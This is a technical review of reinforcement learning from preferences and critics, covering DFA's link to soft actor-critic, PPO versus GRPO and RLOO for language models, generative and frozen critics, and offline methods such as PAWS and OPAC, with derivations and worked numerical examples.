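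$$-\alpha\big(1-P_\theta\big)\Big[\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t^+\mid s_t^+)-\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t^-\mid s_t^-)\Big].$$

Every action in the winning trajectory has the same weight, so the loss does not solve the credit assignment problem.

When a numeric reward is available, DFA can generate comparisons itself. It trains a critic on the reward and draws a batch of 256 states from the replay buffer. For each state $s$, it pairs the action the agent took there with the action the agent took in the nearest state in the buffer by Euclidean distance. The critic evaluates both actions in $s$, and the one with the higher $Q$ value becomes $a^+$. The actor then trains on these pairs with the same loss as for human comparisons, although the printed loss for critic-made pairs omits $\alpha$.

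Like PMPO, DFA uses only the critic's ranking. But PMPO samples its candidates from a recent policy and has a KL term, whereas DFA reuses stored actions and compares them in pairs.

### When the loss recovers soft actor-critic

The main theorem concerns evaluators who follow a Bradley-Terry model on the soft-optimal action values. They prefer $a_1$ to $a_2$ with probability

$$p=\sigma\big(\beta\,[Q^*(s,a_1)-Q^*(s,a_2)]\big),$$

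where $\beta$ measures how consistently they choose the better action. The theorem states that DFA's loss then has the same solution as SAC with entropy weight $\lambda=\alpha/\beta$.

With two actions the proof takes a few lines. Let $d=\log\pi(a_1)-\log\pi(a_2)$. The expected loss is

$$L(d)=-p\log\sigma(\alpha d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\alpha d),$$

and its derivatives are

$$L'(d)=\alpha\big[\sigma(\alpha d)-p\big],\qquad L''(d)=\alpha^2\sigma(\alpha d)\big[1-\sigma(\alpha d)\big]>0.$$

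The only minimum is therefore where $\sigma(\alpha d)=p$, which means $\alpha d=\beta\,[Q^*(s,a_1)-Q^*(s,a_2)]$. Since the two probabilities sum to one, $\pi(a_1)=\sigma(d)$, and so

$$\pi(a_1)=\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\big[Q^*(s,a_1)-Q^*(s,a_2)\big]\Big).$$

This is the entropy-regularised optimum for two actions with $\lambda=\alpha/\beta$.

If two actions have $Q$ values of 1 and 0, with $\beta=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, evaluators prefer the better action with probability $\sigma(1)=0.73$, and the trained policy takes it with probability $\sigma(2)=0.88$. With $\alpha=1$ the policy would match the evaluators at 0.73, and with $\alpha=2$ it would take the better action with probability 0.62.

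Khorasani and colleagues' proof covers any finite number of actions, but one step drops sums over the other actions that need not cancel. The result still holds because the expected loss for each pair is smallest when the modelled preference equals the evaluators' preference, and the softmax achieves this for all pairs at once. For the same reason, the theorem's assumption that all pairs are equally common is unnecessary, as long as the comparisons link all the actions, directly or through other actions.

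The assumption about evaluators matters more. $Q^*$ includes a bonus for the agent's future randomness, weighted by $\lambda$. Evaluators would have to take this bonus into account when comparing actions, and judge differently if the designer changed $\alpha$. The condition is easier to meet with a critic, because $Q$ can be the critic's current estimate. If the algorithm drew each label with probability $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta Q)$, where $\Delta Q$ is the difference between the two estimates, minimising the loss would be the same as SAC's actor update.

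The extension to trajectories is weaker because its proof assumes the policy can assign any probabilities to complete trajectories, provided they sum to one. The product $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ includes the policy's action probabilities but not the environment's transition probabilities, so its values need not sum to one. For example, if the only available action leads to one of two states at random, both trajectories have a product of 1 and the sum is 2.

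Random transitions can also make the loss favour the wrong action. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives 10 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The risky action has a higher average reward of 2, but an evaluator who always picks the trajectory with the higher return will prefer the safe one 80% of the time. The loss therefore makes the safe action more likely than the risky one.

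### Six control tasks with a critic

Khorasani and colleagues compared DFA with SAC on six simulated control tasks: a two-legged walker, a hopper, a swimmer, a humanoid, an inverted pendulum, and a car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill. They ran each method five times per task, for ten million steps per run. DFA matched or outperformed SAC on the walker, hopper, swimmer and humanoid. It also learned the car task, for which the team found no SAC settings that worked. DFA's learning curves were smoother, which the team attributes to the comparisons filtering out noise. Lowering SAC's learning rate reduced its fluctuations but also its returns.

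The Dual-Feedback Actor paper concludes that numeric rewards become unnecessary once the comparisons agree with the optimal $Q$ values. However, the critic in its experiments learned from the true reward at every step. The results show that an actor can learn from a critic's rankings, as PMPO had already shown, but they don't show that an agent can learn without numeric rewards.

The experiments also do not test the theorem, because the action with the higher $Q$ value always wins the comparison. When two actions' values differ by 1, a Bradley-Terry evaluator with $\beta=1$ would choose the lower-valued one about 27% of the time. Never choosing it corresponds to an infinite $\beta$, so the theorem's entropy weight $\alpha/\beta$ is zero and the best policy is greedy.

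A continuous policy shows the effect clearly. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$,

$$\log\pi(a^+)-\log\pi(a^-)=\frac{(a^+-a^-)(\mu-m)}{s^2},$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between the two actions. Whenever the mean is on the winner's side of the midpoint, shrinking $s$ lowers the loss. If this is true of every pair in a state, nothing in the loss stops the policy from becoming deterministic there. Khorasani and colleagues list an entropy weight of 0.01 or 0.1 among DFA's settings but do not explain where it enters. It may have preserved some exploration, as may pairs that pull the policy in different directions.

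Another difficulty is that the second action will often be nearly the same as the first if the policy behaves similarly in neighbouring states, so small errors in the critic can determine which one wins. The buffer held only 20,000 transitions from 32 parallel copies of the environment, or 625 steps per copy, so most of the stored actions came from recent policies.

The small buffer may also have handicapped SAC. Haarnoja and colleagues ran SAC with a buffer of a million transitions and networks with four times as many units per layer. Tuning also gave SAC and DFA different entropy weights on four of the six tasks, including the car. The search for the nearest state made DFA slower per step, and runs on the pendulum took 8 hours on average instead of 6.5.

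### GridWorld with 500 annotators

The second set of experiments removed both the reward and the critic. An agent starts in the middle of a 5-by-5 grid and moves for 20 steps. About half the cells contain a reward drawn from a standard normal distribution, and each move goes in the opposite direction with probability 0.4. Simulated annotators compare complete trajectories using a Bradley-Terry model on the total reward, and the majority of 500 votes decides the winner.

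Such a large panel removes most of the noise. If two returns differ by 0.2, a single annotator picks the better trajectory 55% of the time, but the majority picks it about 99% of the time. The panel behaves roughly like one evaluator with $\beta$ near 20. Khorasani and colleagues report the same pattern in the appendix for larger grids and smaller panels, down to a single annotator on a 20-by-20 grid.

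DFA learned faster than PPO with a reward model and came close to PPO with the true reward. It also did better than an online version of DPO and than ZPG, which estimates the policy gradient from comparisons without a reward model. The team used its own implementation of ZPG because the original code was not available.

All the methods had the same number of environment steps, but not the same amount of feedback. According to the listed settings, the reward model trained on 5,000 pairs of trajectories, which accounts for the 200,000 steps reported for it. A second version trained on twice as many pairs. DFA used a new comparison in each of up to 100,000 iterations. With a panel of 500, that is up to 50 million individual votes. The experiment therefore does not show that DFA needs less human feedback than a reward model. No experiment combined human-style comparisons with numeric rewards,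 although the method is named for this combination.

### What the temperature does

Khorasani and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ in the GridWorld. The table lists their results alongside the theorem's prediction for two actions with values of 1 and 0 and $\beta=1$. It also lists the size of the loss's derivative with respect to $d$ when the two options are equally likely, which is $\alpha/2$.

| $\alpha$ | Predicted probability of the better action | Size of the derivative | Learning in the GridWorld |
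|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.5 | almost none |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.25 | better |
| 0.001 | above 0.999 | 0.0005 | best |
| $10^{-8}$ | above 0.999 | $5\times10^{-9}$ | worse again |

The improvement as $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0.001 agrees with the theorem, which predicts a greedier policy for smaller $\alpha$. Long trajectories strengthen the effect. Suppose a better plan wins only 60% of comparisons because moves often go the wrong way. The log-probabilities of the two trajectories should differ by $\log(0.6/0.4)/\alpha$. With $\alpha=1$ this is 0.41, or about 0.02 for each of the 20 steps, so the policy stays close to random.

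Khorasani and colleagues attribute the drop at $\alpha = 10^{-8}$ to the policy becoming too random when $\alpha$ is very small, but the theorem implies the opposite for a fully trained policy. A more likely cause is that the policy barely trains. They used Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by its typical recent size, so a small $\alpha$ usually slows learning very little. But Adam also adds a constant to the divisor, normally $10^{-8}$, and once the gradients are no larger than this constant, the steps shrink. If this is the cause, the best $\alpha$ depends partly on the optimiser and is a poor guide to the right balance between exploration and exploitation.

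At $\alpha=0.001$ the loss also works differently from what the theorem describes. For small $\alpha$,

$$-\log\sigma(\alpha d)\approx\log 2-\frac{\alpha d}{2},$$

where $d$ is now the difference between the log-probabilities of the two trajectories. The gradient barely depends on $d$, so every comparison pushes the winner up and the loser down by the same amount, however confident the policy already is. In the GridWorld, the current policy generates both trajectories. The update is then REINFORCE with a reward of +1 for winning a comparison and −1 for losing it, which raises the policy's chance of beating its present self. This requires neither a Bradley-Terry model nor any link between log-probabilities and advantages, but it does require fresh trajectories. On a fixed set of comparisons, the same constant push would keep lowering the probability of the losers, as PMPO's negative term does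 without a KL penalty.

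## PPO for language models: when a critic is worth training

Dual-Feedback Actor had trouble with random transitions because they make a trajectory's probability differ from the product of the policy's action probabilities. Text generation has no random transitions. A language model can also answer the same prompt any number of times, so the other responses can partly replace a critic. Early systems that learned from human preferences still trained a critic, mostly with PPO. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu et al., 2026) reports that most open-source developers stopped using critics after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained without one, performed well. The paper's experiments suggest that the better choice depends on the batch size, the length of the task and how much the actor relies on the critic.

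### Text generation as a decision process

A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In the decision process that Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, describe, the state is the prompt $x$ together with the tokens written so far, $y_{<t}$. The action is the next token $y_t$, and the environment simply appends it to the text. The probability of a whole response is therefore

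$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The reward arrives after the last token. One can treat the whole response as a single action, as DPO does, but then a critic can't score the good and bad parts separately.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors wrote example responses, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. This supervised model became both the actor's starting point and the reference policy. Contractors also ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The team fitted a reward model to the comparisons from these rankings, using the Bradley-Terry loss.

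The comparisons from one ranking overlap heavily. When the team shuffled all comparisons together, the reward model was trained on each response up to eight times in a single pass over the data and overfitted. Processing all comparisons from a prompt together solved this and required nine passes through the network instead of 36. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors in their training data 72% of the time and those of other contractors 70% of the time. Two contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

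The team then shifted the scores so that the contractors' responses averaged zero. This shift doesn't change the best policy, because each episode contains exactly one score. In the maze from the first section, adding a constant to every step did change the best policy.

### A KL penalty on every token

An actor that maximises a reward model's score may find unusual text that scores well but that people would dislike. InstructGPT's objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

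$$\mathbb E\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the penalty splits into one term per token. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) gives the resulting token-level reward, which is

$$r_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

for every token, plus the reward model's score $r(x,y)$ at the last one.

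Suppose $\beta=0.05$, and the actor gives a token a probability of 0.6 where the reference gives it 0.3. The reward for that token is $-0.05\log 2\approx-0.035$. A token that the actor makes half as likely as the reference does gets +0.035. Averaged over the actor's choices, the reward is $-\beta$ times the KL divergence, so it is never positive, and longer responses accumulate larger penalties. With an average divergence of 0.02 per token, the expected penalty is 0.1 for 100 tokens and 4 for 4,000. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) warns that this could prevent a model from learning to write long chains of reasoning.

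The best value of $\beta$ depends on the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used 0.05 by default and 0.0325 with 70-billion-parameter reward models. Smaller reward models did not benefit from the weaker penalty.

Even $\beta = 0.05$ restrains the actor only weakly if training runs to completion. The optimum of the objective is the reference policy reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 73% of evaluators would prefer a response that scores one point higher than another. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of choosing the higher-scoring response over the other by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, point out that computing this optimum exactly requires knowing every available action, which for text means every possible response. PPO instead approaches the optimum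 in small steps, so the number of steps also limits how far the actor moves.

### From one score to an advantage for each token

InstructGPT's critic, or value network, starts as a copy of the reward model. According to *OpenRLHF* (2024), this gives reinforcement learning a stable starting point. The reward model scores a finished response, whereas the critic uses an unfinished one to predict the score the current actor will eventually receive, minus the KL penalties still to come. The critic is trained to minimise the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed. InstructGPT's team used only 6-billion-parameter reward models, partly because training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable, which made it less suitable as a starting point for the critic.

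Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), combines the critic's predictions with the observed rewards. It adds up the current and later TD errors, giving less weight to those further ahead:

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the TD error from the first section, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1, not the entropy weight from earlier sections. With $\lambda=0$, the advantage is a single TD error and relies heavily on the critic. With $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=1$, the critic's intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the total remaining reward minus the critic's prediction at step $t$.

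For example, suppose a three-token response earns a score of 2, with no KL penalty. The critic predicts 1.0 from the prompt alone, 1.5 after the first token and 1.2 after the second. With $\gamma=1$, each TD error is the reward plus the change in the critic's prediction, so the three errors are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.8.

| Token | Advantage, $\lambda=0$ | Advantage, $\lambda=0.5$ | Advantage, $\lambda=1$ |
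|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With $\lambda=0$, the second token becomes less likely because the critic's prediction fell after it. With $\lambda=1$, it becomes more likely because the response scored higher than the critic predicted. The right update depends on whether the fall from 1.5 to 1.2 reflects a mistake in the text or an error in the critic.

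A fixed $\lambda$ causes trouble in long responses. With $\lambda=0.95$, the TD error 500 tokens ahead has a weight of $0.95^{500}$, which is less than one part in 100 billion. The final score then has almost no direct influence on the first token, and the update depends entirely on the critic passing the information back. Wei and colleagues therefore adjusted $\lambda$ to the length $H$ of the response, a technique from an earlier method called VAPO:

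$$\lambda(H)=1-\frac{1}{\alpha H}.$$

For long responses, the complete return then has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at the first token, regardless of length. The weight is 0.51 for $\alpha=1.5$, 0.14 for $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.000045 for $\alpha=0.1$.

### The clipped loss

Once the advantages are known, the actor could take a single policy-gradient step and discard the responses. Generating text is expensive, so PPO usually takes several steps on each batch. After the first step, the actor differs from the policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ that wrote the responses. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, correct for this with an importance weight for each token and limit its effect:

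$$\mathbb E_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of the range. With $\epsilon=0.2$, if a token has an advantage of +1 and its probability has risen by 30%, the unclipped and clipped terms are 1.3 and 1.2. The minimum is the constant 1.2, so the token has no further effect on the gradient. If the advantage is −1 and the probability has also risen by 30%, perhaps because of an update meant for other tokens, the terms are −1.3 and −1.2. The minimum is −1.3, so the gradient still pushes the probability down. Clipping thus removes the incentive to go too far in the intended direction but still lets the gradient correct changes in the wrong direction.

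Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with $\epsilon=0.2$ averaged 0.82. A KL penalty on each update averaged 0.74 at best, and updates with no limit averaged −0.39. The full PPO objective can also include an entropy bonus and the critic's squared error, which is needed when the actor and critic share weights, but these experiments used neither.

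Clipping only limits the size of each update, so the KL penalty is still needed to keep many small updates from moving the actor far from the reference policy. If the actor takes only one gradient step per batch, every ratio equals 1 and clipping has no effect.

Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, object that a clipped token has no gradient pulling it back towards the old policy. They replace clipping with a quadratic penalty and maximise

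$$\rho_t\hat A_t-\frac{|\hat A_t|}{2\epsilon}(\rho_t-1)^2.$$

For a positive advantage, this is largest at $\rho_t=1+\epsilon$. Beyond that point the gradient reverses instead of disappearing.

PPO with a critic and a KL penalty worked well for InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. PPO also improved on the supervised model, and contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences. However, PPO worsened performance on some public language benchmarks, which the team countered by mixing in updates from ordinary pre-training. The team did not compare PPO with a critic-free method, so these results don't show how much the critic contributed.

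### Other responses in place of a critic

A critic's prediction for the prompt alone is an estimate of the actor's average score on that prompt. Sampling several responses and averaging their scores gives another estimate, with no second network to train. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each of $G$ responses with the average of the others:

$$\hat A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j.$$

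Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose four responses to one prompt score 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The last three average 0.67, so the first response's RLOO advantage is 1.33. The average of all four is 1, and the squared differences from it are 1, 0, 0.25 and 0.25. Their mean is 0.375, so the standard deviation is 0.61 and the first response's GRPO advantage is $(2-1)/0.61\approx1.63$. An implementation that divides the sum of squares by three instead of four would give an advantage of 1.41.

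| Reward | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.67 | −0.82 |
| 0.5 | −0.67 | −0.82 |

RLOO gives every token in a response the same advantage. In the earlier three-token example, the second token had a lower advantage than its neighbours with the critic, but RLOO would give all three 1.33. On average, tokens that occur mostly in good responses still become more likely, though the actor may need many responses to separate a good step from a bad one in the same text.

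RLOO's baseline does not depend on the response being scored, so it leaves the average gradient unchanged. Subtracting the group average, as GRPO does, only multiplies that gradient by $1-1/G$. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. It makes the update independent of the reward model's arbitrary scale, but it also magnifies tiny differences in score. If the four responses had scored 1.02, 1.01, 1.005 and 1.005, their GRPO advantages would be unchanged, while the first response's RLOO advantage would fall to 0.013.

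The problem is limited for right-or-wrong answers because, as Wei and colleagues note, the standard deviation is at least 0.24 in a group of up to 16 responses with mixed results. Continuous rewards have no such minimum. On one of their control tasks, the standard deviations of different groups came to differ by a factor of about 300,000. Dividing by the standard deviation had little effect on final scores on most control tasks, but on one the version with division scored lower. A reward model also gives continuous scores, so when all responses in a group are about equally good, GRPO may largely amplify the reward model's noise. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division.

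### Critic-free training on learned preferences

Çağatan and colleagues used RLOO and a reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, sampling two responses per prompt. With two responses, RLOO's advantage is the difference between their scores, the same quantity that the Bradley-Terry model turns into a probability. SP3O, a method for control tasks, also learns from pairs without a critic, but it compares segments instead of responses.

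The table shows results on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges which of two responses is better, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. AlpacaEval's length-controlled score corrects for the judge's tendency to favour long responses.

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 3.5 | 5.2 | 59.6 |
| RLOO with clipping | 18.2 | 7.3 | 47.0 |
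| RLOO with clipping, no KL penalty | 16.4 | 8.2 | 44.1 |
| RLOO with quadratic penalty | 17.1 | 11.3 | 55.6 |
| RLOO with quadratic penalty, no KL penalty | 16.1 | 11.6 | 54.2 |

With clipping, the win rate rose fivefold, but most of the gain disappeared after correcting for length, and the model became worse at following instructions. The KL penalty prevented only a small part of this loss, while the quadratic penalty prevented much more. These runs used preference rewards but no critic, so they don't show whether a critic would help. They do show that the form of the policy update can matter a great deal when the actor optimises an imperfect reward model.

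### Batch size, bootstrapping and horizon

Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods used the same actor objective and the same number of trajectories per update, and differed mainly in how they estimated advantages. The objective replaced PPO's usual clipped loss with one that ignored tokens whose probability ratio fell outside a wide range. All the rewards were checkable, and came from simulated control tasks, the correctness of maths answers, and hidden tests of whether an agent had completed a command-line task. The language-model runs had no KL penalty.

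Their explanation for the results is a trade-off between noise and bias in the direction of the update. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between an estimator's average gradient and the true one, so that $c=1$ means the average points exactly the right way. Let $\nu$ be the variance of the estimate relative to its squared average. For a batch of $B$ trajectories, the expected cosine is approximately

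$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

Larger batches reduce the effect of noise, but the expected cosine can never exceed $c$. Suppose a critic gives PPO $c=0.8$ and $\nu=100$, while GRPO has $c=1$ and $\nu=1{,}000$. With 100 trajectories, the expected cosine is 0.57 for PPO and 0.30 for GRPO. With 10,000 trajectories, it is 0.80 for PPO and 0.95 for GRPO. The two methods have the same expected cosine at 1,500 trajectories. Using the critic less for bootstrapping raises PPO's $c$ and moves this crossover to larger batches.

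The team checked the formula by estimating the true gradient in the control tasks from about two million trajectories. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the formula predicted the cosine with a median error of 0.003. PPO's average gradient there always pointed less accurately than GRPO's, but PPO was less noisy in 66 of 90 comparisons.

The next table shows average test scores for the language models. A smaller $\alpha$ means more bootstrapping.

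| Task and batch size | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha=0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha=0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Maths, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Maths, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Maths, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Command line, 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Command line, 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Command line, 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

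PPO led with small batches in both tasks. With the largest batches, GRPO matched lightly bootstrapped PPO and beat the heavily bootstrapped version in maths. The maths scores are averages over three training runs, but each command-line score comes from a single run, so command-line differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

The critic helped more on longer tasks. On Pendulum, a simple balancing task, the batch size at which GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO rose from 4 with 5 actions per episode to 256 with 25 actions and 65,536 with 200. On HalfCheetah with 200 actions, lightly bootstrapped PPO still outperformed GRPO at a batch size of 65,536. A single reward at the end multiplies the log-probability gradients of all the actions, so each additional action adds noise. Wei and colleagues prove that, for bounded rewards, the variance grows at most in proportion to the number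 of actions.

PPO with $\lambda=1$, which uses the critic only as a baseline, scored almost exactly the same as PPO with $\alpha=1.5$ in the control tasks. Much of the critic's benefit therefore required only a separate prediction at each step, without bootstrapping.

Training a critic also takes computation. In the command-line task, PPO with 128 trajectories per update did about as well as GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours of critic pre-training, which several runs shared, but PPO would still use much less computation with all of it included. At 2,048 trajectories, however, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computation.

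The argument about noise should carry over to preference rewards, because a reward model also gives one score at the end. GRPO would then probably catch up at fairly small batch sizes for short chat responses. The exact crossovers are less likely to carry over, partly because a per-token KL penalty adds rewards along the way, which the critic would also have to predict. The critics in these experiments were also given reference answers or grading tests, which don't exist for most open-ended requests, although in maths a critic without them did about equally well. Reducing gradient noise, with a critic or a larger batch, does not correct errors in the reward model's score and may help the actor exploit them sooner.

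### Critics that reason before they score

Poor critics may be one reason GRPO catches up. Shan and colleagues trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often a fixed model would solve maths problems from partially written solutions. Larger critics were hardly more accurate, and results varied a lot between random seeds. The researchers suspect a single pass through a network is too little computation for the task. They also give a theoretical argument, but it concerns specially constructed decision problems, so the experiment is more relevant evidence.

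Their alternative, Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC), uses a language model as the critic. It reads the problem and the partial solution, writes out its reasoning, and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which the algorithm divides by 10 to get a value $\hat v$. The prompt also includes the actor's size and its recent success rate, because the same unfinished solution is worth more in the hands of a stronger model. The critic makes a prediction about every 120 tokens and learns by reinforcement learning with the reward

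$$1-(r-\hat v)^2,$$

where $r$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. If the actor succeeds with probability $p$, the expected reward is $1-p(1-p)-(p-\hat v)^2$. This is highest when $\hat v=p$, so the critic does best by giving its honest estimate.

The generative critic was more accurate than an ordinary critic at every size, and it improved as it grew. Given eight possible continuations of a solution, it picked the best one 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the ordinary critic and 12.5% for guessing. Accuracy depended on knowledge of the actor as well as reasoning ability. GPT-5, which had no training on this actor's results, had a mean squared error of 0.129, while the trained 8-billion-parameter critic reached 0.051.

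The gains for the actor were smaller. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with GenAC averaged 51.9% accuracy on six maths benchmarks, compared with 50.4% with an ordinary pre-trained critic, 50.2% with GRPO and 49.9% with RLOO. Two more runs with the ordinary critic reached 51.2% and 50.9%, so GenAC's lead over the best of them was 0.7 points. Shan and colleagues report only one GenAC run. Most of GenAC's lead came from two benchmarks with only 30 and 40 problems.

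Each GenAC update also takes 2.1 times as much computation as a PPO update and 3.8 times as much as a GRPO update. With the same computation, GRPO could train on almost four times as many responses. This might not close the gap, since GRPO's test scores in Wei and colleagues' maths runs did not improve when the batch size rose from 1,024 to 4,096. A comparison using equal computation would show whether it does.

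The rewards here were again checkable. A maths solution often contains a visible error that lowers its chance of success, and reasoning can help a critic find it. With preference rewards, the critic would instead have to predict the reward model's score for an unfinished response, including any bias in that score. Better predictions would assign credit more precisely, but only with respect to the reward model's score.

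### A frozen critic as the reward

InstructGPT used its reward model to initialise the critic. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *Unlocking the Critic*, using a trained critic as the reward. They first ran ordinary PPO on maths problems with known answers. With $\gamma=\lambda=1$, the critic's target at every token is the final result, so it learns to predict the probability of success. They then froze the critic and continued to train the actor without checking any more answers. The critic in this method, called reward-free policy optimisation (RFPO), provides the reward for each response and the baseline for each token. It can also score responses that hit the length limit before reaching an answer.

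Given one correct and one incorrect response to the same problem, the critic scored the correct one higher about 84% of the time. But it also scored longer responses lower than shorter ones with the same result. As a result, an actor trained on the raw score shortened its responses by 73% within 100 steps.

Li and colleagues corrected the bias using 512 responses with known results. They compared scores across lengths separately for right and wrong answers, subtracted the effect of length, and turned the corrected score into a reward of 1 or 0 with a fixed threshold. The threshold was necessary because all the runs with a continuous reward eventually got worse as response lengths drifted, although one first reached 29.2% on the AIME 2026 competition, above the 25.0% peak of ordinary PPO. With a threshold, a response just above it earns as much as one far above it, so the actor has less to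 exploit.

After 300 steps, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 41.1% for RFPO and 41.8% for PPO with real answers. Both started from a model that already scored 40.0% after 700 steps of ordinary PPO. This left little to gain, so the similar results are only weak evidence that the frozen critic can replace the real reward. The method also relied on about 560,000 checked responses to train the critic.

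RFPO's clearest advantage is with unfinished responses. With a 4,096-token limit, which cut off about half of the responses, RFPO averaged 47.6% in validation, compared with 46.6% for PPO, and used 19% fewer GPU-hours. With a 1,024-token limit, almost no responses finished and the critic became unreliable. The actor's success rate rose from 5.5% to 19.3% in training, where the limit applied, but its validation accuracy without the limit fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

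Li and colleagues also blame critics' poor reputation partly on how people train actors. In their earlier runs, taking 2 to 16 gradient steps per batch made the actor's entropy collapse or drift upwards, with or without real rewards. Taking a single step on the whole batch made training stable.

RFPO's rewards come entirely from checkable answers. Preference-based learning already has a frozen network that supplies the reward, the reward model. The new step would be to train a critic on the reward model's scores and use it to judge long responses before they finish, at the risk of adding the critic's errors to the reward model's. The safeguard against length bias is harder to transfer because it requires responses known to be right or wrong. A comparison shows only which of two responses is better, and evaluators may have good reasons to prefer the longer one.

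## PAWS and OPAC: learning from a fixed set of comparisons

RFPO generates new responses during training, even though its reward is a frozen critic. Offline methods have only a fixed set of recorded trajectories and comparisons between them, which makes a critic's errors harder to correct. The critic's TD target includes the value of the actor's next action, and if the data never covered that action in that state, the critic can only extrapolate its value.

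Suppose a state has ten actions that are all worth 0, and the critic's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates is then about 1.5 on average, and the actor learns to choose the action with that estimate. An online agent would try the action, and the result would correct the critic. Offline, the error remains, and bootstrapping passes it back to earlier states.

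*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by training the actor only on recorded actions. OPAC, the method in Ren and Xie's *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), keeps a critic that bootstraps but makes it pessimistic. It looks for a value function that fits the data but is unfavourable to the current policy.

### Many step scores fit the same label

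PAWS (preference learning with advantage-weighted segments) trains a network $A_\phi(s,a)$ with the Bradley-Terry loss. It assumes that people compare segments by their summed advantages, as in the regret model, so the loss depends only on the sums $A_\phi(\tau)=\sum_t A_\phi(s_t,a_t)$.

Suppose the winning segment has four steps whose advantages sum to 1, and the losing segment's advantages sum to −1. The predicted probability of the label is $\sigma(2)=0.88$ and the loss is 0.13. The table shows three ways to divide the winner's total among its steps. It also shows the exponential weights an actor would use if it weighted each step separately or the segment as a whole.

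| Advantages of the four steps | Weight of each step | Weight of the segment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.28, 1.28, 1.28, 1.28 | 2.72 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2.72, 1, 1, 1 | 2.72 |
| 3, −1, −1, 0 | 20.1, 0.37, 0.37, 1 | 2.72 |

All three cases have the same loss. With a separate weight for each action, the actor would imitate all four actions equally in the first case and almost only the first action in the third. With one weight for the whole segment, the update is the same in all three cases. Other comparisons can narrow down the step scores, but 50 comparisons of 64-step segments provide only 50 binary answers about 6,400 steps.

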